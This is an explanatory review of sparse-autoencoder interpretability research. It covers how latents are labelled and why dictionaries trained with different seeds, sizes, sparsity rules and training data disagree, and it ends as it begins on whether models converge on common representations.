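# Whether language models share a vocabulary of features, and whether features survive fine-tuning and new data

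## What a feature is, how it gets its name, and what a shared vocabulary would need

Interpretability research examines a trained neural network's internal workings to explain how it produces its output. In language models, researchers look for features, which are properties of the input that a model appears to represent, such as a passage being in French or a word naming a number. A common tool for finding them is the sparse autoencoder, a small auxiliary network that breaks a model's internal state into a few active units out of many thousands. Researchers then give each unit a short description, or label. The resulting list of labeled units is specific to one model, one layer and one training run of the autoencoder, and the procedure does not match its entries to those of any other list.

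A shared feature vocabulary would supply that tie with a list of features, a rule for finding each one in any model, and a label for each that holds in all of them. Some authors call this an ontology. Kendiukhov (2025), in *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models*, lists a universal "vocabulary" of features across architectures and training runs as an open problem, and adds that researchers have only a poorly defined concept of a feature. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, also find no satisfying formal definition. In practice, researchers use "feature" for whatever their tools find and people can describe.

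### Activations, directions and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, it passes a vector, or list of numbers, through a stack of layers. Each layer adds its result to this vector, which is called the residual stream. The vector's values at a given layer are called activations, and researchers read most features from them. The vector's length differs between models. *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) studied four small models, including Llama-3.2-1B, which has 2,048 numbers per token, and Gemma-3-1B, which has 1,152.

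Individual neurons make poor units of analysis because they often respond to several unrelated kinds of input, so most current work looks for directions in the space of activations instead. Under the linear representation hypothesis, a concept corresponds to a direction, the distance along that direction gives the concept's intensity, and several concepts at once appear as the sum of their vectors. Sharkey and colleagues distinguish a weak version of the hypothesis, that some concepts work this way, from a strong version, that all of them do. The weak version is well supported, but experiments have shown the strong version to be false for some models.

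A space of 2,048 dimensions has room for only 2,048 directions at right angles to one another, and a language model presumably needs far more concepts than that. Superposition is the hypothesis that models store more features than they have dimensions by letting the features' directions overlap. The overlap does little harm if each feature is rarely active, because overlapping features are then seldom active together. Older methods such as principal component analysis cannot recover features stored this way, because they return at most as many directions as there are dimensions.

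### The sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder rebuilds an activation from a small number of directions chosen out of a large stock. In the notation of Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, an encoder turns the activation $x$ into a much longer vector $z$, and a decoder turns $z$ back into an approximation $\hat{x}$:

$$z = \sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{pre}}$$

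Each entry of $z$ is a latent. Column $i$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the decoder direction of latent $i$, the vector that the latent adds to the rebuilt activation when it is active. The latents and their directions make up the dictionary. It is useful to have separate words for latents and features because a latent is only a candidate for a feature. Training guarantees only that it helps to rebuild activations.

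The function $\sigma$ decides which latents are active, and the main variants of the autoencoder differ in this step. The original form uses the ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, and adds an L1 penalty on the sum of the latent activations:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1$$

The penalty pushes most latents to zero, but it also shrinks the ones that should stay on. Training could also reduce the penalty just by making $z$ smaller and the decoder directions longer, so researchers usually fix those directions at length 1. Gao and colleagues instead use the TopK rule, which keeps the $k$ largest values and sets the rest to zero. They train on the reconstruction error with no sparsity penalty, though in practice they add a small term to revive unused latents. A third rule, JumpReLU, comes from *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024). It gives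 each latent its own threshold $\theta$, leaves values above the threshold unchanged and sets the rest to zero. Its penalty is $\lambda$ times the number of active latents, whatever their size. That number changes in jumps, which gives training no slope to follow, so the method estimates one from values in a narrow window around the threshold.

A small example shows the difference. Take an activation of two numbers, $x = (2.2,\ 2.1)$, and a dictionary of three directions: $d_1 = (1, 0)$, $d_2 = (0, 1)$ and $d_3 = (0.6,\ 0.8)$. This gives more latents than dimensions, as superposition requires. Let $b_{\text{pre}}$ be zero. Set the rows of the encoder equal to the decoder directions, as Gao and colleagues do at the start of training. The encoder then computes how far $x$ extends along each direction: 2.2 for the first, 2.1 for the second, and $0.6 \times 2.2 + 0.8 \times 2.1 = 3.0$ for the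 third.

| Activation rule | Latent activations | Rebuilt vector | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, no encoder bias | 2.2, 2.1, 3.0 | (4.0, 4.5) | 9.0 |
| ReLU, encoder bias of −2.2 | 0, 0, 0.8 | (0.48, 0.64) | 5.09 |
| TopK with $k = 1$ | 0, 0, 3.0 | (1.8, 2.4) | 0.25 |
| JumpReLU with $\theta = 2.5$ | 0, 0, 3.0 | (1.8, 2.4) | 0.25 |

With a plain ReLU, all three latents stay on and the rebuilt vector is about twice as long as it should be. A negative bias turns off the two weaker latents but also cuts the strongest from 3.0 to 0.8. TopK and JumpReLU avoid both errors because they separate choosing which latents stay on from setting their magnitudes. A trained ReLU autoencoder would have better weights than the ones in this example, but it has the same trade-off.

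Real dictionaries are much larger. Ognev and colleagues use 32,768 latents, with 128 active per token. Gao and colleagues trained a dictionary of 16 million latents on GPT-4, using 40 billion tokens. In dictionaries this large, many latents can stop activating altogether. Without countermeasures, up to 90% did so in Gao and colleagues' trials, compared with 7% in the finished 16-million-latent dictionary.

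### How a latent gets its label

After training, a latent has a number and a direction but no name. To name it, researchers run a large body of text through the model, record where the latent is active, and have a language model describe what the activating passages have in common. In a typical set-up, *Group-SAE* (2024) takes 64 random latents from each dictionary and records their activations over 10 million tokens. The labelling model is then given 20 snippets of 32 tokens for each latent, ten that activate it and ten drawn at random.

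A second language model then grades the label. In detection scoring, it receives the label and a set of passages, and must pick out the passages that activate the latent. In fuzzing, it must identify the particular tokens that do so. In simulation, an older and more compute-intensive method, it predicts the activation on every token, and the predictions are compared with the real values. According to *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026), detection and fuzzing together correlate at 0.61 with simulation while using about a fifth of the tokens and a seventeenth of the time. That correlation is too low to treat the methods as interchangeable, so their scores should not be compared directly. For scale, labels for the latents of a randomly initialised autoencoder in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) scored 0.55 on fuzzing and 0.54 on detection, barely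 above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

The choice of passages affects the label. If the label-writer sees only the passages that activate a latent most, the label tends to be too narrow, because it misses what the latent does at moderate activation. A uniform sample tends to make the label too broad. Labels written from passages at several levels of activation scored better than labels written from the top passages alone.

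A wrong label can still score well. Gao and colleagues describe a latent that is active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The label "the word *stop*" scored well on an earlier simulation-based measure because it covers every case where the latent is active, even though it also covers many where the latent is inactive. They expect this problem to get worse as dictionaries grow and latents become more specific. Few labels pass stricter grading. When Ognev and colleagues tested four separately trained dictionaries, between 4.1% and 10.2% of the labels reached the 0.9 threshold for clearly identifying their latent. Labels also depend on the text they were drawn from and may fail on other inputs.

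Even an accurate label of this kind describes only the inputs that activate a latent, not how the latent affects the model's output. To find that out, researchers have to intervene, for instance by adding the latent's decoder direction to the activations while the model generates text and observing how the text changes. This technique is called steering, and the added direction is called a steering vector.

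### Measures for comparing dictionaries and models

Explained variance measures how much of the variation in activations a dictionary rebuilds. With $\bar{x}$ as the average activation and sums over all tokens in a test set,

$$\text{explained variance} = 1 - \frac{\sum \|x - \hat{x}\|^2}{\sum \|x - \bar{x}\|^2}$$

If the average in the small example above were $(0.2,\ 0.1)$, the activation would lie at a squared distance of 8 from it, and the error of 0.25 would leave 3% of that unexplained. The separately trained dictionaries of Ognev and colleagues explain 81% to 87% of the variance in their models.

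The unexplained part of the activations can matter more than its size suggests. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations with the output of their 16-million-latent dictionary, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's training compute. The same dictionary scored 98.2% on a common measure, but that measure assigns 0% to deleting the activations entirely, which does so much damage that almost any reconstruction scores well by comparison.

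Cosine similarity compares two directions $u$ and $v$ in the same space using the formula $\cos(u, v) = u \cdot v / (\|u\|\,\|v\|)$. It is 1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones, and 0.6 for $d_1$ and $d_3$ in the example.

Jaccard overlap is the number of members two sets share, divided by the number that belong to at least one of them. The sets may be the latents that two models use, or the tokens on which two latents are most active. If two latents share 25 of their 50 strongest tokens, their Jaccard overlap is 25/75, or one third. Some studies give the plain count instead, 25 of 50, which sounds higher.

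Activation correlation measures how closely two latents rise and fall together over the same text, using the Pearson correlation between their token-by-token activations. Activations of 0, 0, 4, 0, 2 and of 0, 0, 2, 0, 1 correlate perfectly, although one latent is twice as strong as the other. Ognev and colleagues keep the tokens on which only one of the two latents is active, because dropping them would hide real disagreement. Comparing latents across models also requires matching tokens. One model may treat "1989" as a single token while another splits it into "198" and "9", so researchers have to realign the text before comparing activations.

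### What would make a vocabulary shared

A latent's number doesn't help to find its counterpart in another dictionary. Suppose that latent 3 in the small dictionary above is active on number words. If we swap two rows of the encoder and the matching two columns of the decoder, the number-word latent becomes latent 1. The rebuilt vector and the loss stay exactly the same, so training doesn't favour either order. The latents in a dictionary of 32,768 can likewise come in any order, so "latent 3" in one dictionary has no relation to "latent 3" in another, even when both describe the same layer of the same model. Numbers carry over only when several models are connected to one dictionary. Kim, Mun and Han (2026) built an interface of this kind in *One Adapter Pair per Model*, which lets them reuse one set of indices across models.

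A shared vocabulary therefore needs a rule for finding the same unit in another model. Within one model, units can be compared by the cosine similarity of their decoder directions. This can't be computed between Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-3-1B, because one model's directions have 2,048 entries and the other's have 1,152. Even in models of equal width, the same dimension need not represent the same thing. Comparing units across models therefore requires either correlating their activations on the same text or using a stitch, which is a learned linear map from one model's activations to the other's.

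Once a latent in the new model has been matched to one in the old model, the old label must also fit the new latent. This needs a separate test, because two latents can be each other's best match and still be poor matches. The natural test is to score the old label against the new latent's activations, using the methods originally used to grade it.

The unit should also have a similar effect on the output. Ognev and colleagues distinguish this from agreement in meaning, since two models may activate a latent in similar contexts but use the information differently when predicting the next word. A label that fits the inputs may be enough for someone who only wants to search or monitor a model's activations, but anyone who wants to change the model's behaviour through the latent also needs the effect to carry over.

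All of this can fail even when both models represent the same information. In the small example, a dictionary with only $d_1$ and $d_2$ rebuilds $x$ exactly, as 2.2 of one and 2.1 of the other. A dictionary that also contains $d_3$ can describe the same vector nearly as well with one latent at 3.0. A probe, a simple classifier trained on activations to detect one chosen concept, could detect number words whichever dictionary is used. Success with a probe in two models is evidence that both represent the concept, but it is little evidence of whether their dictionaries share a latent.

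### What it costs to have none

Without a common list of features, researchers must redo most of the work for each model. Kim and colleagues write that probes, sparse autoencoders and tools that put activations into words must be rebuilt or rediscovered for every new language model. Ognev and colleagues make the same complaint about dictionaries and labels. Even within a single model, researchers usually train a separate autoencoder for each layer.

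Training a dictionary takes substantial compute. At the sizes Ognev and colleagues use, the encoder and decoder for one layer of Llama-3.2-1B have about 134 million weights, while the whole model has roughly a billion. Sharkey and colleagues note that a dictionary typically has more parameters than the layer it is meant to explain. Gao and colleagues found that, with the number of active latents held constant, larger models need larger dictionaries to reach the same error, so the compute required grows with the model.

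Labelling latents has become cheap. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* estimates that labelling 1.5 million latents costs about $1,300 with open models and the cheaper scoring methods, down from about $200,000. That is less than a tenth of a cent per label, compared with 13 cents before. Probes take more work because each needs a set of labelled examples for its concept, and Sharkey and colleagues warn that defining one can take substantial human effort. The examples can be reused on a new model, but the classifier has to be fitted again to the new activations. The results of analysis are the hardest to transfer. If a researcher has shown by steering that a latent makes a model refuse requests, that finding refers to one column of one decoder matrix. In the next model, somebody has to find the corresponding latent, if there is one, and repeat the experiment.

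## Why two dictionaries of the same model disagree

Two sparse autoencoders trained on the same layer of the same model may reconstruct the activations equally well but learn different latents. Matching latents between dictionaries is therefore a problem even within one model. The latents in each dictionary depend on the random seed, the number of latents, the rule that keeps most of them inactive, and the text used to produce the activations.

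### The random seed

A random seed sets an autoencoder's starting weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two autoencoders that differed only in their seeds. Both had 32,768 latents and processed the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. Both autoencoders reconstructed the output of one feedforward block (the part of a layer that processes each token separately) in Pythia-160M, a small open model.

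Because latents come in an arbitrary order, Paulo and Belrose had to pair them before comparing them. They used the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total cosine similarity. They ran it separately on the decoder directions and the encoder directions, the vectors the encoder uses to detect each latent. A latent counted as shared if both runs gave it the same partner and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7. Only 42% of the latents met this standard. In a dictionary of about 131,000 latents for the larger Llama 3 8B, 30% did.

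The similarities fell into two clusters, close matches and pairs with little in common. Paulo and Belrose call latents without a close match "orphans". One orphan was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while its assigned partner was active on single characters or short strings inside longer words. In a closely matched pair, both labels described adverbs of frequency such as "often".

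Training with seven more seeds brought the total to nine dictionaries, but about 35% of the latents in any one of them still had no counterpart in the other eight. This share fell slowly with each added dictionary, and a curve that levels off above zero fitted the decline better than one that approaches zero. Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement to the training loss, which has many local minima, and the seed determines which one training reaches.

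Dictionaries trained from the same random seed can look more alike than dictionaries trained independently. Paulo and Belrose learned from researchers at Google DeepMind that every dictionary in Gemma Scope, a public collection for the Gemma 2 models, started from the same seed. They suspect this explains some of the success others have had in matching latents between dictionaries for different layers.

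### How often a latent comes back

A comparison of two runs shows only whether a latent recurred once. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, estimated how often each latent recurs. They trained 96 TopK dictionaries on the residual stream at layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents and 64 active per token. All of them received the same billion tokens in the same order. Gerasimov and colleagues then took one dictionary as the anchor and searched the other 95 for each of its latents:

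$$\hat{p}_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left\{\max_j\, \cos\big(d_i^{(0)},\, d_j^{(k)}\big) \ge 0.7\right\}, \qquad N = 95$$

$d_i^{(0)}$ is the decoder direction of latent $i$ in the anchor, and $d_j^{(k)}$ is that of latent $j$ in the $k$-th other dictionary. The term in braces is 1 if the closest direction in that dictionary has a cosine of at least 0.7 with $d_i^{(0)}$, and 0 otherwise. A latent with a close match in 38 of the 95 dictionaries has a reappearance rate of 0.4. Gerasimov and colleagues call a latent stable if its rate is at least 0.95 (91 or more matches) and unstable if its rate is at most 0.05 (four or fewer).

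About 52% of the latents were stable and 10% were unstable. The rest lay in between, with more near the top of the range than in the middle. These shares are approximate even for this layer, since another table in the same paper gives 45% and 8% for the same layer and dictionary size, without explanation.

On average, about 75% of latents had a match in another dictionary. That is well above Paulo and Belrose's 42%, but the two figures come from different models and different points in the network. Paulo and Belrose also required the encoder directions to agree. Gerasimov and colleagues let several latents share one counterpart, but one-to-one matching produced almost the same set of matches, with a Jaccard overlap of 0.978.

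When Gerasimov and colleagues increased the training text from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the share of unstable features fell at first and then levelled off near 8%. The share also varied widely between models and layers. At the same dictionary size, it was 22% at layer 4 of GPT-2 and 0.5% at layer 18 of Gemma-2 2B.

### Dictionary size

If autoencoders uncovered a model's true list of features, a larger dictionary would contain every feature in a smaller one, plus those the smaller one had no room for. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit breaks down into smaller ones). They trained eight dictionaries, with 768 to 98,304 latents, on layer 8 of GPT-2 and measured how the reconstruction error changed when they moved latents from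 larger dictionaries into smaller ones.

Some of the added latents reduced the error, so they carried information the smaller dictionary lacked. Most of these latents had decoder directions with a cosine similarity below 0.7 to every direction in the smaller dictionary. Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 were new in this sense, and adding them all to the smallest dictionary cut its error by almost 10%. One of them was active on the phrase "make sure", and its cosine similarity to the nearest latents in the smallest dictionary was only about 0.3.

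Other latents increased the error when added to the smaller dictionary, because it already represented the same content. Leask and colleagues could still swap them in for the latents they resembled. Sometimes one broad latent in the smaller dictionary corresponded to several narrower ones in the larger dictionary, which is called feature splitting. Leask and colleagues cite an earlier example in which a latent for base64 text (data encoded as characters) split into separate latents for letters, digits and encoded ASCII text.

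Latents also merged. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six latents needs two to describe a blue square, one for "blue" and one for "square". A dictionary with nine latents can give each combination its own latent, so it needs only one. Using one latent is sparser, so training favours it, even though "blue square" adds no information. Likewise, $d_3$ in the small example from the previous section is 0.6 of $d_1$ plus 0.8 of $d_2$.

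To find out how common such combinations are, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the 49,152 decoder directions of one large dictionary. It had 2,304 units and used about four of them to rebuild each direction. The latent for Albert Einstein broke down into units for science, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given the labels of a latent's units, a language model picked that latent's own label out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. The units also resembled the latents of an ordinary dictionary of similar size. But they explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, so they missed much of what distinguished the larger dictionary's latents.

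Narrow latents can also leave gaps in broad ones. In an example Paulo and Belrose take from Chanin and colleagues (2024), a dictionary has one latent for words starting with L and another for the token "lion". The broad latent may stay inactive on "lion" because the narrow one already covers it, an effect called absorption. The label "starts with L" is then wrong for some words, and which words those are depends on the dictionary's narrow latents. Paulo and Belrose doubt that absorption is the main reason dictionaries trained with different seeds differ, because longer training increases both absorption and the overlap between seeds.

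No dictionary size in these experiments produced a definitive set of features. Paulo and Belrose found less overlap between seeds as dictionaries grew. When Gerasimov and colleagues increased the size from 16,384 to 65,536 latents, the share of unstable latents fell from 22% to 9% at layer 4 of GPT-2 but rose from 6% to 47% at layer 7 of Pythia-160M. Leask and colleagues recommend choosing a size to suit the task.

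### The sparsity rule

Leask and colleagues compared GPT-2 dictionaries of equal size and found that 94% of the latents had a counterpart above 0.7. Most of the difference from Paulo and Belrose's 42% probably comes from the activation rule. Leask and colleagues used ReLU with an L1 penalty, while Paulo and Belrose used TopK in their main experiments. When Paulo and Belrose compared the rules on GPT-2, the dictionaries with an L1 penalty overlapped more.

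Gerasimov and colleagues measured the effect of the rule while holding the layer, model and number of latents constant. One of the variants they tested, HierarchicalTopK, trains a single dictionary to rebuild activations well at several sparsity levels.

| Rule | Active latents per token | Explained variance | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
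| ReLU with L1 penalty | 91 | 85.6% | 0.6% | 76.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 87.6% | 2.8% | 71.6% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 90.2% | 3.8% | 60.2% |

In general, the more stable dictionaries explain less of the variance in the activations. The ReLU dictionaries have almost no unstable latents, but with about 60 active latents they explain roughly six percentage points less variance than TopK. At the high end, JumpReLU explains the same 90.2% of variance as TopK with a third of TopK's share of unstable latents, but it uses 13 more active latents per token.

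The loss functions may explain why the L1 penalty helps. The TopK loss measures only reconstruction error, so two dictionaries that reconstruct the activations equally well have the same loss. With an L1 penalty, the dictionary whose feature activations have the smaller sum has the lower loss. Gerasimov and colleagues likewise suggest that such constraints leave fewer near-equivalent solutions.

In TopK dictionaries, allowing more active latents reduces stability. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained dictionaries from three seeds on Pythia-70m, whose residual stream has 512 dimensions. They counted a latent as stable if it had a match in both of the other dictionaries. About 64% were stable with 64 active latents per token, 56% with 128, and only 3.4% with 256. At 256, 69% of the latents never activated, but even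 among those that activated regularly, only about 16% were stable.

### The training text

An autoencoder learns only from the activations it receives, so the choice of text also affects the dictionary. Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *FaithfulSAE*, proposed that dictionaries are less reproducible when the text is unlike anything in the model's training data. To ensure that the text suited the model, they had each model write its own, starting from an empty prompt. They trained two TopK dictionaries with different seeds on each corpus and counted the latents that matched at a cosine similarity of 0.7.

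Pythia 2.8B was not trained to follow instructions. When its dictionaries were trained on text the model had written, 29% of their latents matched, compared with 22% for two datasets of instructions and answers and 13% for FLAN, another such dataset. For Pythia 1.4B, only FLAN made a clear difference, with 61% of latents matching against 71% for the other three datasets. When Pythia 2.8B's dictionaries were trained on text written by Pythia 1.4B instead of its own, the overlap fell from 29% to 23%.

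In five models from GPT-2 to Llama 3.1 8B, dictionaries trained with different seeds overlapped less when trained on the model's own text than on either of two web corpora, except on GPT-2, where the model's own text beat one of the corpora by half a percentage point. Cho and colleagues suggest that web text already covers what these models learned. Their results support avoiding text that is foreign to the model, but not replacing web text with the model's own. They changed only the seed within each corpus, so the overlap figures don't show how well dictionaries trained on different corpora agree.

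The amount of training text has a larger effect. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with one trained on 500 million, using Paulo and Belrose's standard for a shared latent. With BatchTopK, which applies the TopK limit to a whole batch of tokens, the shared portion was 2%, 17% and 29%, respectively. With ReLU, it was 28%, 41% and 47%. The dictionaries trained on 25 and 50 million tokens still preserved the model's predictions about as well as the one trained on 500 million.

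Even at 5 million tokens, matching by encoder direction and matching by decoder direction gave the same counterpart for 67% of the BatchTopK latents. But matched latents did not always have the same meaning. In one ReLU pair with moderately similar directions, the latent from the dictionary trained on less data was active on medical words, while its counterpart was active on mathematical expressions and code. Only closely aligned pairs, such as two latents for comparative adjectives and adverbs, had matching labels. Transferring labels therefore requires a strict similarity threshold as well as a best match.

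The dictionary also depends on which activations the autoencoder is trained on. Ghosh and colleagues compared a random sample with one chosen to be as varied as possible, which contained more large-magnitude activations. The varied sample gave better label scores in 79% of comparisons but worse reconstruction.

### Different directions for the same space

Dictionaries trained from different seeds can have different latents even when they represent the same information. Suppose some of a model's activations lie in a plane and point in every direction equally often. One dictionary covers the plane with three latents at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and another uses latents at 60, 180 and 300 degrees. Latents cannot take negative values, but either set can rebuild any vector in the plane from at most two active latents. For example, a vector of length 1 at 30 degrees is 1.15 times the latent at 0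 degrees plus 0.58 times the latent at 120 degrees in the first dictionary, and 1.15 times the latent at 60 degrees plus 0.58 times the latent at 300 degrees in the second.

Rotating the whole trio changes neither the error nor the number of active latents, so training does not favour any one position. But every latent in one dictionary is 60 degrees from its nearest neighbours in the other, so the highest cosine between them is $\cos 60° = 0.5$, and no pair meets a matching threshold of 0.7. The labels would also differ, since each latent responds to a different range of directions.

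More data would not resolve this disagreement. Ghosh and colleagues prove that dictionaries trained on different amounts of data from the same source approach the same directions as the data grows, but they assume that training finds the best solution and that there is only one, apart from the order of its latents. The second assumption fails in the plane, where every rotation is equally good.

Gerasimov and colleagues tested the idea on artificial data built from 100 known feature directions in a 32-dimensional space. Eighty of the directions were unrelated, and the other 20 lay in one plane. Each artificial activation was the sum of eight directions. TopK autoencoders trained from different seeds recovered the 80 unrelated directions almost every time. Latents for the 20 in the plane had a reappearance rate of only about 0.25, although the dictionaries recovered much the same plane.

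The evidence from GPT-2 is suggestive but weaker. Gerasimov and colleagues measured effective rank, which estimates how many dimensions a set of directions occupies. Unstable latents occupied 59% to 65% of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, while stable latents occupied about 80%. The main dimensions of the unstable latents in one dictionary also accounted well for the unstable latents in others. But 59% of 768 is about 450 dimensions, far more than the two in a plane. Gerasimov and colleagues write that their results don't prove that every unstable latent arises this way.

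Some concepts may naturally have this kind of geometry. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) examined concepts that vary continuously, such as age, temperature and colour. In Llama-3.1-8B, the activations for such a concept lie on a curve or curved surface, called a manifold. The days of the week form a loop. Moving an activation gradually from the centre of the "Wednesday" activations to that of the "Thursday" activations shifted the model's predictions smoothly, so the shape affects the output.

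A dictionary can represent such a manifold in different ways. Bhalla and colleagues call it capture when a small fixed group of latents is active everywhere on the manifold and their relative strengths give the position. In tiling, each latent covers one stretch, so one might be active around Monday and another around Thursday. Bhalla and colleagues found in experiments that dictionaries often mixed the two, with many redundant latents active at each point, which they call dilution. On artificial data, capture worked best with about four active latents per activation.

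Bhalla and colleagues prove that capture succeeds under certain conditions, one of which limits how much the decoder directions may overlap. If the manifold spans $n$ dimensions, the cosine between any two directions in the dictionary must be below $1/(2n-1)$ in absolute value. A loop spans two dimensions, so its limit is one third. The trios above exceed it, since two directions 120 degrees apart have a cosine of −0.5. Outside these conditions, a manifold may have many equally good tilings. Bhalla and colleagues argue that different seeds should then give different latents, with each dictionary dividing the same curve at different points.

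On the geometric account, a latent could also count as stable merely because the other dictionary has some direction nearby. If the second trio in the plane had been only 40 degrees away from the first, every latent would have passed the threshold, because $\cos 40°$ is 0.77. Lim and colleagues checked for this by comparing the latents' activations across the test tokens. Matched latents had a median correlation of 0.90, while the median for the second-best match in the other dictionary was no more than 0.03. So a match usually identified the same unit, at least in these dictionaries.

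### Plausible labels from a random model

Labels alone don't show whether a latent is reproducible. Gerasimov and colleagues cite work by Heap and colleagues (2025), who trained autoencoders on language models with random weights. The latents still received plausible labels, although the models had learned nothing from text. Unlike the randomly initialised autoencoder in the previous section, whose labels scored barely above guessing, these autoencoders were trained, and only the language models were random. A random model's activations still depend on its input tokens, so an autoencoder can find latents that respond to particular words.

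Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the test with a randomly initialised GPT-2. Many labels again reached high detection scores, but the latents rarely recurred across seeds. The share of stable latents collapsed, whereas in the trained GPT-2 it stayed large over a wide range of cosine thresholds. A label can predict when a latent is active, and so score well on detection, even if the latent reflects nothing the model learned. Recurrence across seeds is a partial check on this.

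### Whether unstable latents matter

One defense of the method is that the unstable latents have little effect, so the important part of the vocabulary is already shared. The main evidence for this comes from Gerasimov and colleagues, who removed randomly chosen latents from a dictionary and measured how much explained variance fell. They then fed the resulting reconstructions back into GPT-2 and measured how much worse it predicted the next token.

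Unstable latents are active on an average of 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. To compensate, Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable latents, which by those averages deletes more activations from the unstable group than from the stable one. Removing stable latents still did much more damage on both measures.

Among latents with good label scores, 39% of the unstable ones had labels that mentioned a substring, such as "words starting with 'Whit'", compared with 11% of the stable ones. Labels that mentioned a phrase made up 4% of the unstable group and 32% of the stable group. Lim and colleagues also found that a latent's contribution to reconstruction predicted its stability well in Pythia-70m.

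The reply is weaker as a defence of individual labels. The removal test compared only stable and unstable latents, and about 38% of latents at layer 7 of GPT-2 were neither. A latent with a reappearance rate of 0.5, for example, is missing from half of all runs but was left out of the test. Many of Paulo and Belrose's orphans may be in this middle group, since a latent counted as an orphan if it was missing from just one other dictionary. Some orphans had excellent labels. One, for words typical of legal language, had a detection score of 0.91, although the latent it was paired with in the other dictionary was unrelated. Some orphans were also active more often than latents that all nine dictionaries shared.

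An average over ordinary text is also a poor measure of latents that matter only on rare inputs, because a latent that is active once in a million tokens has almost no effect on average loss, whatever it does on that token. The removal test also covered only one layer of GPT-2, where a tenth of latents were unstable. In Pythia-160M's largest dictionary, 47% were. The test therefore supports trusting a dictionary's overall account of the activations more than any single latent in it.

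### Remedies and their costs

The most direct remedy is to train several dictionaries and keep the latents that recur across them. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents of independently trained dictionaries, removed near-duplicates and built a new dictionary from the 16,384 latents with the highest reappearance rates. After brief further training on about 2 million tokens, the new dictionary explained almost as much variance as an ordinary one and contained far fewer unstable latents. The average label score rose from 0.82 to 0.85. The new dictionary did slightly worse on two tests that remove latents to change what a classifier can detect.

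Pooling avoids the trade-off between stability and explained variance, but it multiplies the training compute by the number of runs. The further training also lowered the reappearance rates of some selected latents, which Gerasimov and colleagues take as a sign that less stable directions are useful for reconstruction.

Other remedies constrain a single run. Archetypal dictionaries, which Fel and colleagues introduced in 2025 for vision models, tie each decoder direction to typical points in the training data. Gerasimov and colleagues couldn't get competitive reconstruction from them on text. In ordered dictionaries, which Wang and colleagues proposed the same year, progressively longer initial segments of the list of latents must each reconstruct the activation, so a latent's position is no longer arbitrary. HierarchicalTopK imposes a related nested constraint. In the table above, it reduced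 the unstable share from 9.8% to 2.8% but lowered explained variance by 1.6 percentage points. Gerasimov and colleagues also changed the loss to give more weight to directions in which activations vary little, which reduced instability but made reconstruction substantially worse.

Lim and colleagues use a single run to predict which latents are stable, without changing the dictionary. They compute six statistics for each latent, including its activation frequency, average strength and contribution to reconstruction, and fit a simple classifier to them. They score the classifier by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random stable latent above a random unstable one. Guessing would score 0.5. The classifier reached 0.87 on Pythia-70m, compared with 0.61 for activation frequency alone.

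The best single statistic was neighbour crowding, the average cosine between a latent's decoder direction and its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary, which scored 0.82. Latents in crowded regions were more stable. Lim and colleagues had expected the opposite because, much as in the plane example, they thought a crowded region would leave more room for rotation. One explanation they offer is that crowded regions hold important concepts that every run represents with many latents.

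Fitting the classifier still requires dictionaries from several seeds, but the classifier can then be reused. One fitted on Pythia-70m scored 0.82 on the larger Pythia-410m, close to the 0.83 of a classifier fitted on that model directly. On GPT-2 it scored 0.41, worse than guessing, but this rose to 0.77 when Lim and colleagues rescaled the statistics to GPT-2's own range. The classifier transferred less well between stages of training. When fitted on dictionaries trained on 50 million tokens, it scored at most 0.70 on dictionaries trained on a billion.

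## Whether models converge on a common representation

Two dictionaries can disagree because training divided the same activations in different ways. Whether two models arrange their activations alike is a separate question, which researchers study by comparing whole activation spaces, before any autoencoder breaks them into latents. In these studies, a representation is the full set of vectors that a model assigns to a collection of inputs.

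### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argued that the representations of different neural networks are becoming more alike. They proposed that networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, which they named after Plato's idea of an ideal reality behind appearances. On this view, a model's architecture, training objective and even the kind of data it learns from should affect its representations less as models improve.

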